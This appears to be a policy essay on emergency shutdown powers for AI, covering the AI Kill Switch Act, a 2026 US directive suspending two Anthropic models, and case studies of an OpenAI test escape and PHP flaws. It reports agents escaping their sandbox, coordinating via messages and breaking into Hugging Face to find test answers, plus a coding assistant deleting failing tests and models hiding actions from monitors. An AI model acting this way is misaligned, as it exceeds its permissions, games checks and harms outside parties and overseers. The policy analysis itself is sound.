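China also sorts emergencies into levels in advance. Its 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents has four levels of severity and four colours of warning, from blue to red, much like Beijing's smog alerts. A 2025 guide from the national committee for cybersecurity standards applies four incident levels to generative AI services and divides a company's response into four phases: preparation, monitoring and warning, handling, and review. The guide is closer to a template for a standby plan than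 to an order, and the legal force comes from other rules.

California's SB 53 gives officials little beyond information. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the state's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report, according to a California Assembly analysis. Another Assembly analysis, of the July 2025 draft, contrasts the bill with SB 1047, which would have required developers to maintain the technical ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not include that requirement.

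President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for developers to work with the government before they release frontier models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the process as a mechanism for voluntary collaboration, so a developer can decline without breaking a rule.

### Eighteen days in June

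The government sent its first shutdown order ten days later, on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using two models. These were Fable 5, which was on general release, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was open only to selected organisations. Anthropic could not screen out foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

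Officials feared that attackers could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable from the market voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. If so, the government followed the same course as in Birmingham, where officials wrote to the steel mills and foundries before going to a judge.

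Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the directive by letter in June 2026, and it took effect within hours because one company controlled access to both models. Birmingham's order had needed a judge and a night of phone calls. No judge weighed the evidence before Lutnick signed the letter, and Anthropic says it gave no details of the danger.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed a group of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Bove puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government dropped the remaining controls, and Fable 5 became available again. The organisations whose defences suffered most from the shutdown regained access first. EPA's model air rules similarly exempt pharmacies and food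 shops, but they name the exemptions before an emergency, whereas the government took two weeks to work out its exceptions.

In return, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test new models before release, and to work with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. On 26 June another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes that developer as calling this a "short-term step". Review before release is still formally voluntary, but developers now know what may happen if they refuse.

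The legal basis for the Commerce Department's directive is weak. Mayer Brown reports that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis. One customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

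The department has since written public rules about chips but not about models. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule the Commerce Department's export agency issued in November, restricts foreign data centres that rent out computing power to companies from countries of concern. It also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights but was never enforced. An official who wanted to use export law to stop another model would therefore probably have to send another letter.

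### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues in an article that the June directive shows why the country needs his bill. He writes that officials had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He introduced the bill on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he must reintroduce it, but by then he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, who will have the majority.

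The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system or builds one into its own, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A large deployer that resells another firm's model could therefore be covered. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

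Both thresholds leave gaps. At $2 for an hour's use of one AI chip, $100 million buys 50 million hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model, one of the best open-weight models of its time, took about 2.8 million hours, roughly one-eighteenth of that. This figure leaves out earlier experiments, which might count toward the threshold. The price of computing tends to fall, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger models.

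The revenue test may be worse. If it applies to each model separately, the developer of a model released this spring would be exempt for that model until next January at the earliest, because the model had no sales last year. Frontier models often have a successor by then, so the test could miss the developers of the newest models, the ones the sponsors had in mind. A court might read the test as covering all of a company's large models together, and officials could also fix the problem when the department makes its required yearly update to both definitions.

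Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to require covered companies to keep the ability to:

- stop a model from producing output
- cut off its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the model down

Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

If the Secretary decides, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of it. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary reports to Congress. Requiring a check after every order improves on the Mon Valley rule, under which plants keep records but need not submit them.

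The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $20 million is about two weeks' sales, and no such company could pay it for long. For a company with $50 billion, it is about 15 percent of a day's sales, which the company might choose to pay if it thought a shutdown would make it lose the race. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, where defying a judge would be riskier for the company than paying a fine.

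A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in effect during the review. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not specify whether the court may pause the order during the appeal, though courts normally can.

### Where the list of steps came from

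The part of the bill most like a ladder is a list of measures called a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The phrase "deployment corrections" is also the title of a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. A deployment correction is a change to a released AI system to limit harm. *Deployment Corrections* borrows the idea of planning such changes in advance from cybersecurity, where firms write incident response plans because they expect some attacks to succeed.

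Their paper arranges the options roughly by severity. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a feature or ability, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper also proposes four stages of work (preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery) and advises developers to warn business customers in advance that the model may be restricted or shut down in any of these ways. A bank that has agreed to this can prepare for a slower service or a missing feature, much as a factory prepares for an emergency order with its standby plan.

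The bill's list runs from throttling a model (by slowing it down, limiting its users or giving it less computing power) to disabling an ability, suspending the model and shutting it down. It also includes moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. This is possible because a developer usually still has the previous model, but the factories had no equivalent, since a steel mill has no spare furnace that pollutes less.

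The researchers wrote for developers, who could adopt their toolkit or leave it, and the bill would not quite make it compulsory. The Secretary "shall consider" requiring the graduated measures, but could then require only a plain off switch. A summary in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) makes the bill sound stronger, saying it would "authorize and establish" a graduated framework. The four actions that the bill names as possible orders are the drastic ones, and throttling appears only on the list of measures to consider. An official could probably still order throttling, because the order has to be proportionate, but a company would have no legal duty to have built the controls for it.

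### An incident has to come first

Officials who declare an air pollution episode rely on a reading and a forecast that the bad air will last. Under the Kill Switch Act the Secretary could give an order only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage
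- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only one of these requires anybody to have suffered harm. A model that hid its actions from a monitor could trigger an order before it had hurt anyone, so the bill is less backward-looking than the words "has occurred" suggest. But every item on the list is about what the AI system does by itself. If criminals stole a model's weights, or testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, officials would have no power to act until a covered incident occurred. Gomez and colleagues thought both events, among others, should escalate at once, even without proven harm.

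The bill would not clearly have helped in either case that its sponsors cite. Users carry out jailbreaks, and Anthropic knew of none that had led to harm before the June directive. The July breach in which an OpenAI system got into Hugging Face began inside a test, and the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The drafters almost certainly did not have the breach in mind, because the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The sponsors could easily amend the bill to count any test that affects outsiders' computers.

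The definition of loss of control is so wide that it could apply every day. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work is pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Anthropic says that hundreds of millions of people used Fable 5. With that many users, small departures like this are certain, and a developer that took the definition literally would report them constantly. CISA would have to decide which reports mattered without a measure, like the concentration of a pollutant, to separate trivial events from serious ones.

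Fifteen days is also a long time to wait for a report, given that Birmingham's episode lasted about four days, from the first high readings to the rain. The Secretary could act sooner on information from elsewhere, such as a victim or a news report, but the bill doesn't require a faster report for urgent dangers.

### California's next step

California may act before Congress does. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed an executive order calling for an expert panel on new AI safety measures, according to *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (Chen, 2026). The order also directed the panel to study how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

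Its recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to write "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

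A containment protocol checked by someone outside the company would be the closest thing in AI to a factory's standby plan. Officials could reject a weak protocol before an emergency, as Allegheny County did with U.S. Steel's plan. The governor's summary does not specify what would count as an emergency or who would declare one. A cap on self-improvement would also work before any incident, unlike the federal bill's orders.

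None of this is law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Congress could also stop him. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published an outline on 19 November that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She had not published a matching bill by the end of the month. Lieu, who is drafting a separate bill on testing and disclosure, also wants federal standards to be a minimum. American air law mostly treats federal standards this way. California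 may set stricter limits than the federal ones, and states write their own episode plans on top of a federal requirement.

### Whom an order can reach

Whoever gives the order, its effect depends on where the AI runs.

| Where the AI runs | Whom officials could order | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own service | The developer | Stolen copies, if there are any |
| Inside other companies' products | The developer, or each deployer | Products that can switch to another model |
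| As downloaded open-weight copies | Large hosting companies; everyone else one at a time | Private copies |
| On a foreign developer's service | Local hosts and network operators | The service abroad |
| On computers it has broken into | The owners of those computers, once officials find them | Copies that nobody has found |

The first row covers the most capable American models. Officials are better placed here than they were in Birmingham, because they could name the companies from memory and a developer can stop every copy it runs with one instruction. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Refinery engineers know in advance which pressure or temperature should trip the system, whereas a government order to an AI developer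 depends on an official's judgement that something has gone wrong.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. O'Brien, Ee and Williams left them out of their paper because a developer cannot enforce restrictions on copies that other people hold. The Kill Switch Act probably excludes many open-weight developers too, since it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service and earn large sums from it. When the department updates the Act's definitions, however, it must consider how developers make their weights available. Lieu says the bill is urgent because closed-weight models are already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

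Officials could still curtail some use of the largest open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Most people who use one do so through a company that rents out the hardware, and officials can find those companies. An order to a dozen hosts might stop most of the use within days. It would not stop a determined criminal group with its own servers, or anyone running a smaller model on a laptop. An order like this could limit a widespread harm, such as dangerous medical advice from a model, much better than it could stop a few people from building a weapon.

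National borders also limit orders. The EU's Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and foreign providers of general-purpose models must generally appoint a representative in the Union. The Commission can therefore keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot make a company in California or Hangzhou stop running it elsewhere. An American order to an American developer goes much further. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, users in London and Delhi lost it too, although their governments had no say. Against a Chinese developer, the US government could do little more than order American hosts and network operators to stop carrying its models. Delhi's air officials face a similar limit with smoke from neighbouring states.

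An order also hurts people who rely on the AI system and have done nothing wrong. Birmingham's order and the model air rules both made allowances for plants that cannot stop at once. AI orders need a similar allowance, but mostly for customers. A developer can stop a system in minutes, while a hospital that uses it to sort urgent referrals may need days to return to its old procedure. An abrupt shutdown might do more harm there than the fault that prompted the order.

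The Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider the risk that a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure, and the measures it lists include moving to a backup or earlier version. These provisions help only if deployers have prepared. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, which probably reduced the disruption, but a flaw that affected a whole family of models would remove that fallback. A deployer that kept a contract with a second developer and tested switching to it once a year would lose much less.

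### Cutting the power

If a developer refused to act or had lost control of its system, officials might consider cutting the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law. They would most want to do it when a moderately dangerous system was running on hardware they could identify. Even then, they would realistically have to go through the courts, unless the private firms involved acted on their own.

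Their white paper sets out five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Officials may not know where the AI is running. Data centres have on-site backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. It is also unclear which institutions have the authority. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

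That criticism applies only partly to the Kill Switch Act, because the bill would make companies build and keep the controls, and CISA would verify that they had used them. It does apply to the hardest case, an AI agent that has copied itself to other people's computers, where the developer's off switch would not reach the copies. A telephone list like the one government lawyers used in Birmingham would help only after somebody had found the machines.

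### The objection to emergency powers

Some critics consider an emergency order more dangerous than the AI it would curtail. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long warned that presidents use emergency powers for purposes that have little to do with emergencies, and that these powers outlast the events that prompted them. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later. Opponents raised the same fear in 2010, when senators proposed emergency powers over vital computer networks in a bill that opponents called an internet kill switch. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests in January 2011, and the American bill never passed.

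The objection is serious for AI because millions of people now use these systems to write, look things up and argue about politics. A government that can shut down a chatbot can threaten to do so when it dislikes the chatbot's answers, and the threat alone may be enough to change them. Smog orders carry little of this risk because a blast furnace is not a means of expression, and anyone can look up the particle readings that justify closing one.

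The June directive gives the critics some evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and that nobody could tell why it had singled out Anthropic. Months earlier, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so some observers suspected a grudge. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was still working out undisclosed safety measures with companies, and that lawmakers called its approach "ad-hoc".

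Lieu uses the same episode to argue the opposite. He reasons that officials will act in a crisis whether or not they have a suitable law, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". His bill would require consultation, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the response in court, none of which accompanied the June letter. Although the directive hurt Anthropic, the company also supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is transparent, fair, set out in law and based on technical facts.

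That is a good answer to the charge that a law would create a dangerous new power, since the government has shown that it will claim such a power anyway. It does less to address the worry about abuse, because the bill's safeguards are thinner than those in air pollution law. An EPA emergency order under section 303 expires after 60 days unless the agency goes to court, while an order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. The report to Congress need not be public, the bill exempts company submissions from disclosure laws, and its definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover almost any model that an administration wanted to punish.

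Congress could borrow the missing protections without weakening the government's power to act fast. It could make an order lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it, and require the Secretary to publish the reasons with technical details removed. Anthropic's two models were back within eighteen days, so a two-week limit would not have constrained the government much in June.

The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so an administration could bypass the new procedure and send a developer another letter.

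## How would a tiered AI scheme handle a real incident?

Lieu wants a procedure in place before the next emergency. Testing a procedure on past emergencies is a quick way to find its faults, and two from 2026 have good enough timelines for that. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. In October, news leaked that researchers had used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Anyone writing a scheme now already knows about both incidents, so a scheme that handles them badly would probably do worse on an incident nobody expected.

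### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is only an illustration, and no government has adopted or proposed it.

| Level | Trigger | Audience | Request or order | Legal force | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private notice | An AI system gets past limits its developer set, or researchers find a serious flaw before any known attack | The government's cybersecurity agency and firms at risk | Developers report within 24 hours and pause the work concerned; firms prepare fixes and check their records | Binding on developers, advice for others | When the developer or software maker has fixed the fault, or after 14 days unless officials renew it |
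| 2. Public advisory | An outsider suffers an attack, or details of the danger leak | Anyone who can protect themselves; developers | Install fixes or cut outside access; developers slow or restrict the system | Voluntary | After 14 days unless officials renew it |
| 3. Curtailment order | Officials know which system is doing harm and expect it to continue for 12 hours or more | The developer and large hosting companies | Carry out standby plans: limit users, disable an ability, stop tests | Binding, with fines | When outside examiners confirm the fix, or after 14 days unless a judge extends it; level 2 follows |
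| 4. Shutdown order | Level 3 fails, or the harm is already severe | The same companies, and deployers | Stop the system; deployers switch to backups, with extra time for hospitals | Binding, with fines and review by a judge | The system restarts under level 3, then level 2 |

Most of the scheme's parts come from the air pollution rules. Level 1 is private, like the watch that precedes an air pollution alert. Level 3 relies on standby plans and a forecast that the harm will last, and the alert for a serious incident drops one level at a time. The measures at levels 3 and 4 come from the AI Kill Switch Act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, describes them as ranging from throttling a model to shutting it down completely. The 14-day limits are close to the 15 days that the task force on the terror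 alert colours recommended.

Chatham House, a think tank in London, has recommended crisis powers of roughly this kind for AI. The powers would take effect automatically when triggers that governments had defined in advance were met. Officials could then temporarily restrict a company's operations, subject to the courts and strict transparency rules.

The scheme's levels depend on what has happened and who can do something about it, so an incident can start at any level. The scheme leaves out model capability because a level based on it would never come back down.

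### Who knew what in July

OpenAI was testing models on hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards, when they escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the exercises. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report.

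| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | AI agents reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff let the evaluation run on | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | Its security staff, who did not grasp what the agents were doing |
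| 8 July | OpenAI finished repairs, and agents got back onto the internet the same day | Apparently nobody |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping tests | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
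| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |

According to the agents' own records, they ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server at 17:24 on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI, which could have switched the system off, did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, and Hugging Face did not learn whose system had attacked it until the 21st. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion by itself, two days after detecting it.

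The scheme could have done the most good at Level 1. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the on-call staff saw it and decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An automatic rule would have removed the staff's discretion, as a measured average does in the Mon Valley. The rule would also stop some harmless tests, and nobody has published how often such alerts are false alarms. But with a false alarm at this level, the developer would lose only a few days of work and the public would not be affected.

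The events of 8 July show a weakness in the scheme. OpenAI repaired its systems, resumed testing and lost control of the agents again within the day. The scheme would have allowed the restart, since level 1 lets a developer decide for itself when the fault is fixed. An outside check before the restart, which the table reserves for level 3, might have caught the problem, but the examiners would have had to see something that OpenAI's own security team missed.

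A public advisory would not have helped most people. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, so ChatGPT users had no precaution to take. An advisory could have helped people who had left Hugging Face credentials in public view, because the agents found 14 that worked. It could also have led other platforms to search their records for the same kind of intruder. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, notes that the incident affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first reported. One was a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the agents entered that customer's application on 9 July. To help that customer, officials would have had to issue the advisory by 8 July, when nobody at OpenAI understood what was happening. Hugging Face's own announcement on 16 July, five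 days after the break-in, served the purpose of a level 2 advisory without an official scheme.

Level 3 would have come too late to stop the tests. Officials could not have known whom to order before 20 July, and by then OpenAI was already stopping them. An order might still have helped set conditions on the restart. Level 4 would have been a mistake, since shutting down OpenAI's public services would have cut off its customers without affecting the unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

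Hugging Face's defence suggests that the table also needs a provision for helping the organisation under attack. According to Tom's Hardware, the company first asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Claude model to analyse the attack logs. Because the logs contained real attack commands, safeguards against misuse led both models to refuse. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In a working scheme, a level 2 declaration would also unlock help for the victim, and developers would have to agree beforehand on how to verify who that is.

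### Would the Kill Switch Act have applied?

The bill probably would not cover the OpenAI hack because it excludes structured testing, although Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu pointed to the hack when he argued for the bill. Homeland Security could argue that breaking into another company is not structured testing, whatever exercise the models were meant to be doing. OpenAI could answer that the agents were working on test questions throughout, and its own account would support that. The exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and should not have to report every success. But Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during tests before release, so the exclusion could leave out a kind of incident that three large developers have now had.

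The bill's revenue test is another obstacle, because OpenAI never offered the research model to customers. Unless officials counted OpenAI's large models together, the law would not cover the research model, the main cause of the incident.

Suppose the government won both arguments, so that the 15-day deadline for reports applied. If OpenAI learned of the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August, two weeks after it had disclosed the incident publicly. If the 15 days ran from the alert of 27 June, the report was due on 12 July, the day after the break-in. Only if they ran from the observations in late May would the report have been due in time, by the middle of June. But the team that made those observations did not know what they meant. The 24-hour deadline at level 1 would have made the June alert useful only if somebody had recognised it as reportable.

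### October: flaws in PHP

The October case began in private, as it would under level 1. PHP's developers saw the first signs of the problem in 2024, but they knew of no way to exploit it, and a small security team that worked by consensus could not agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, calls the delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, one of several groups auditing PHP with the help of AI, reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day.

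The foundation then worked on a fix in secret. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that it planned to get the fix to the largest web hosts before the public heard anything. The secret lasted 70 days, but Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker infers that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

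At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* identifies one source of the leak as someone who did not know the information was restricted. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that copies kept circulating after the company deleted it, which helped others develop attacks. The foundation observed several attempted attacks that evening but saw none succeed. It says the security company Chainguard released the fix early on Wednesday, before the agreed time, so attackers could study it while everyone else waited. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions.

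The foundation released the fix to everyone later on Wednesday, a day early. Cybersecurity agencies in several countries, including Britain and the United States, advised organisations that could not install it at once to consider going offline. Hundreds of sites went offline that day. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the BBC that it had shut down several systems as a precaution until it could repair them safely (Alion, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*, 2026). Reports of Wikipedia outages in the United States stood at 3,195 at 15:35 UTC, and Wikimedia marked its maintenance complete about nine hours later, at 00:30 (EconoTimes, *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work*, 2026).

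BBC pages for programmes such as *Doctor Who* also went down on Wednesday, though the BBC had not yet confirmed why, according to *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線* (Alion, 2026). By Thursday, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) listed the broadcaster among those protecting their services. The British government had taken down 32 of its own services, mostly as a precaution rather than because of confirmed break-ins, according to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026).

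### A warning to people who could use it

No air quality study found a response like this one. Hundreds of organisations gave up something valuable within hours of a warning, though most could not have been fined for ignoring it. Unlike a driver on an action day, a website owner who closes her site for a night protects herself, by keeping attackers out of her own records. The October case is good evidence that warnings work when the people warned are also the people at risk.

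The visible response is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from organisations with security staff and nobody has counted the owners who did nothing. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15 percent, used versions so old that they no longer receive fixes, so updating was a much bigger job for their owners. Cisco's security researchers suggested that about half of vulnerable systems may never get the fix. Many owners also did not know that the warning applied to them. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, and an expert at the security firm Sophos told the BBC that finding every copy was the largest difficulty. Air quality alerts avoid this problem because everyone in a smoggy city breathes the air, but a standby plan for a website would have to start with an inventory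 of its software.

Level 1 gave most of the protection, because the largest hosts had the fix before attackers learned of the flaws. Level 2 was the right response on 20 and 21 October. Levels 3 and 4 had no target, because no AI system was doing the harm. Stopping the models that found the flaws would have slowed the people using AI to check their own systems, and attackers would still have known about the flaws.

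Developers could have helped with a narrower measure. Tom's Hardware reports that when Anthropic restored Fable 5 in June, it added a single filter to block one technique for finding flaws. Officials at level 2 could have asked every large developer to refuse help with attacks on PHP for two weeks. Such a request would take developers little effort and leave the models' other uses unaffected, but it could not reach copies of open-weight models. It would also need an exception for defenders, who would otherwise be refused help as Hugging Face was.

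### Was it a false alarm?

On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japan's banks had gone offline anyway. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers did exploit the flaws, but not on a mass scale. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

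Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers with links to China compromised 24 firewalls, hit targets in four countries and got into a network connected to the US government. That is serious espionage, but not the catastrophe that led councils and broadcasters to close their sites.

Counting break-ins cannot settle the matter, because precautions lower the count. Closing a website removes a target, whereas staying indoors does not change an ozone reading, so an air agency can check its forecast the next day. The best available comparison is with sites that stayed up without the fix. By Whittaker's account, millions were still unrepaired on 30 October, and no wave of attacks had reached them. The difficulty of the attack therefore probably protected most owners more than a night offline did. But nobody could be sure of that on the 21st, because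 the German cybersecurity agency's view that the flaws were harder to exploit than expected was not reported until the next day.

A precaution that turns out to be unnecessary can still be a sound decision. As with closing the windows against smoke, going offline makes sense when the chance of a break-in is greater than the cost of closing the site divided by the loss that closing would prevent. If a break-in costs 200 times as much as a night offline, closing is worthwhile at any chance above 0.5 percent, even though at that threshold 199 of every 200 closures would, on average, prove unnecessary. For a bank, a night offline might cost a tenth as much as a break-in, which would raise the threshold to 10 percent. The same warning could therefore justify closing a museum's website but not a bank's. This is a strong argument for keeping such measures at level 2, where each owner decides, because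 an order at level 3 would have treated both sites alike.

But taking a system offline also harms people other than its owner, such as bank customers who cannot pay a bill and had no part in the decision. Unnecessary alarms may also weaken the response to later ones. Visitors to the Los Angeles zoo could not check whether a smog alert had been right, but a company with security staff can look through its records the next week, see that nothing happened, and may then take the next warning less seriously.

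### Warnings that attackers read

Attackers, unlike smog, can respond to a public alert. On 17 July, WordPress, software that runs many websites, released an emergency fix for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site with one anonymous request. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit it came about 90 minutes later, before most administrators had read the advisory. A competent attacker can work out a flaw from its fix. The PHP flaws were much harder to exploit, so the different outcomes in July and October do not prove that careful secrecy helped, though it is very unlikely to have done harm.

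AI agents may also read public advisories. OpenAI says some of the agents in the July incident had read the published paper about the test they were taking. If a detailed public account of how they escaped had come out while they were still loose, they might have read that too.

Telling defenders first is the usual answer, and the difficulty is deciding how many to tell. If each organisation in on the secret has a chance q of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is

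1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where n is the number of organisations. With an invented q of 0.5 percent, telling 20 organisations carries about a 10 percent risk of a leak, and telling 200 carries about a 63 percent risk. A circle of 20 leaves out nearly every hospital and town council, which then learn of the danger at the same moment as the attackers. Officials choosing whom to include would also be choosing who gets protection first, and large companies would usually win.

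The October timeline shows a second fault in the illustrative scheme. Its level 2 begins when an outsider suffers an attack, and Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October. If officials had treated that attempt as the trigger, they would have issued a public advisory with no general fix available, and thousands of attackers would have started looking for a flaw that perhaps a handful knew about. A better rule would keep the notice private, while sharing it with more people, until either the fix is ready or the details are spreading anyway. That would have put the public advisory at about 15:00 on the 20th, when the largest hosts already had the fix but most other owners would not get it until the next day. Until then, the only useful advice for those owners was to find every copy of PHP and be ready to switch it off.
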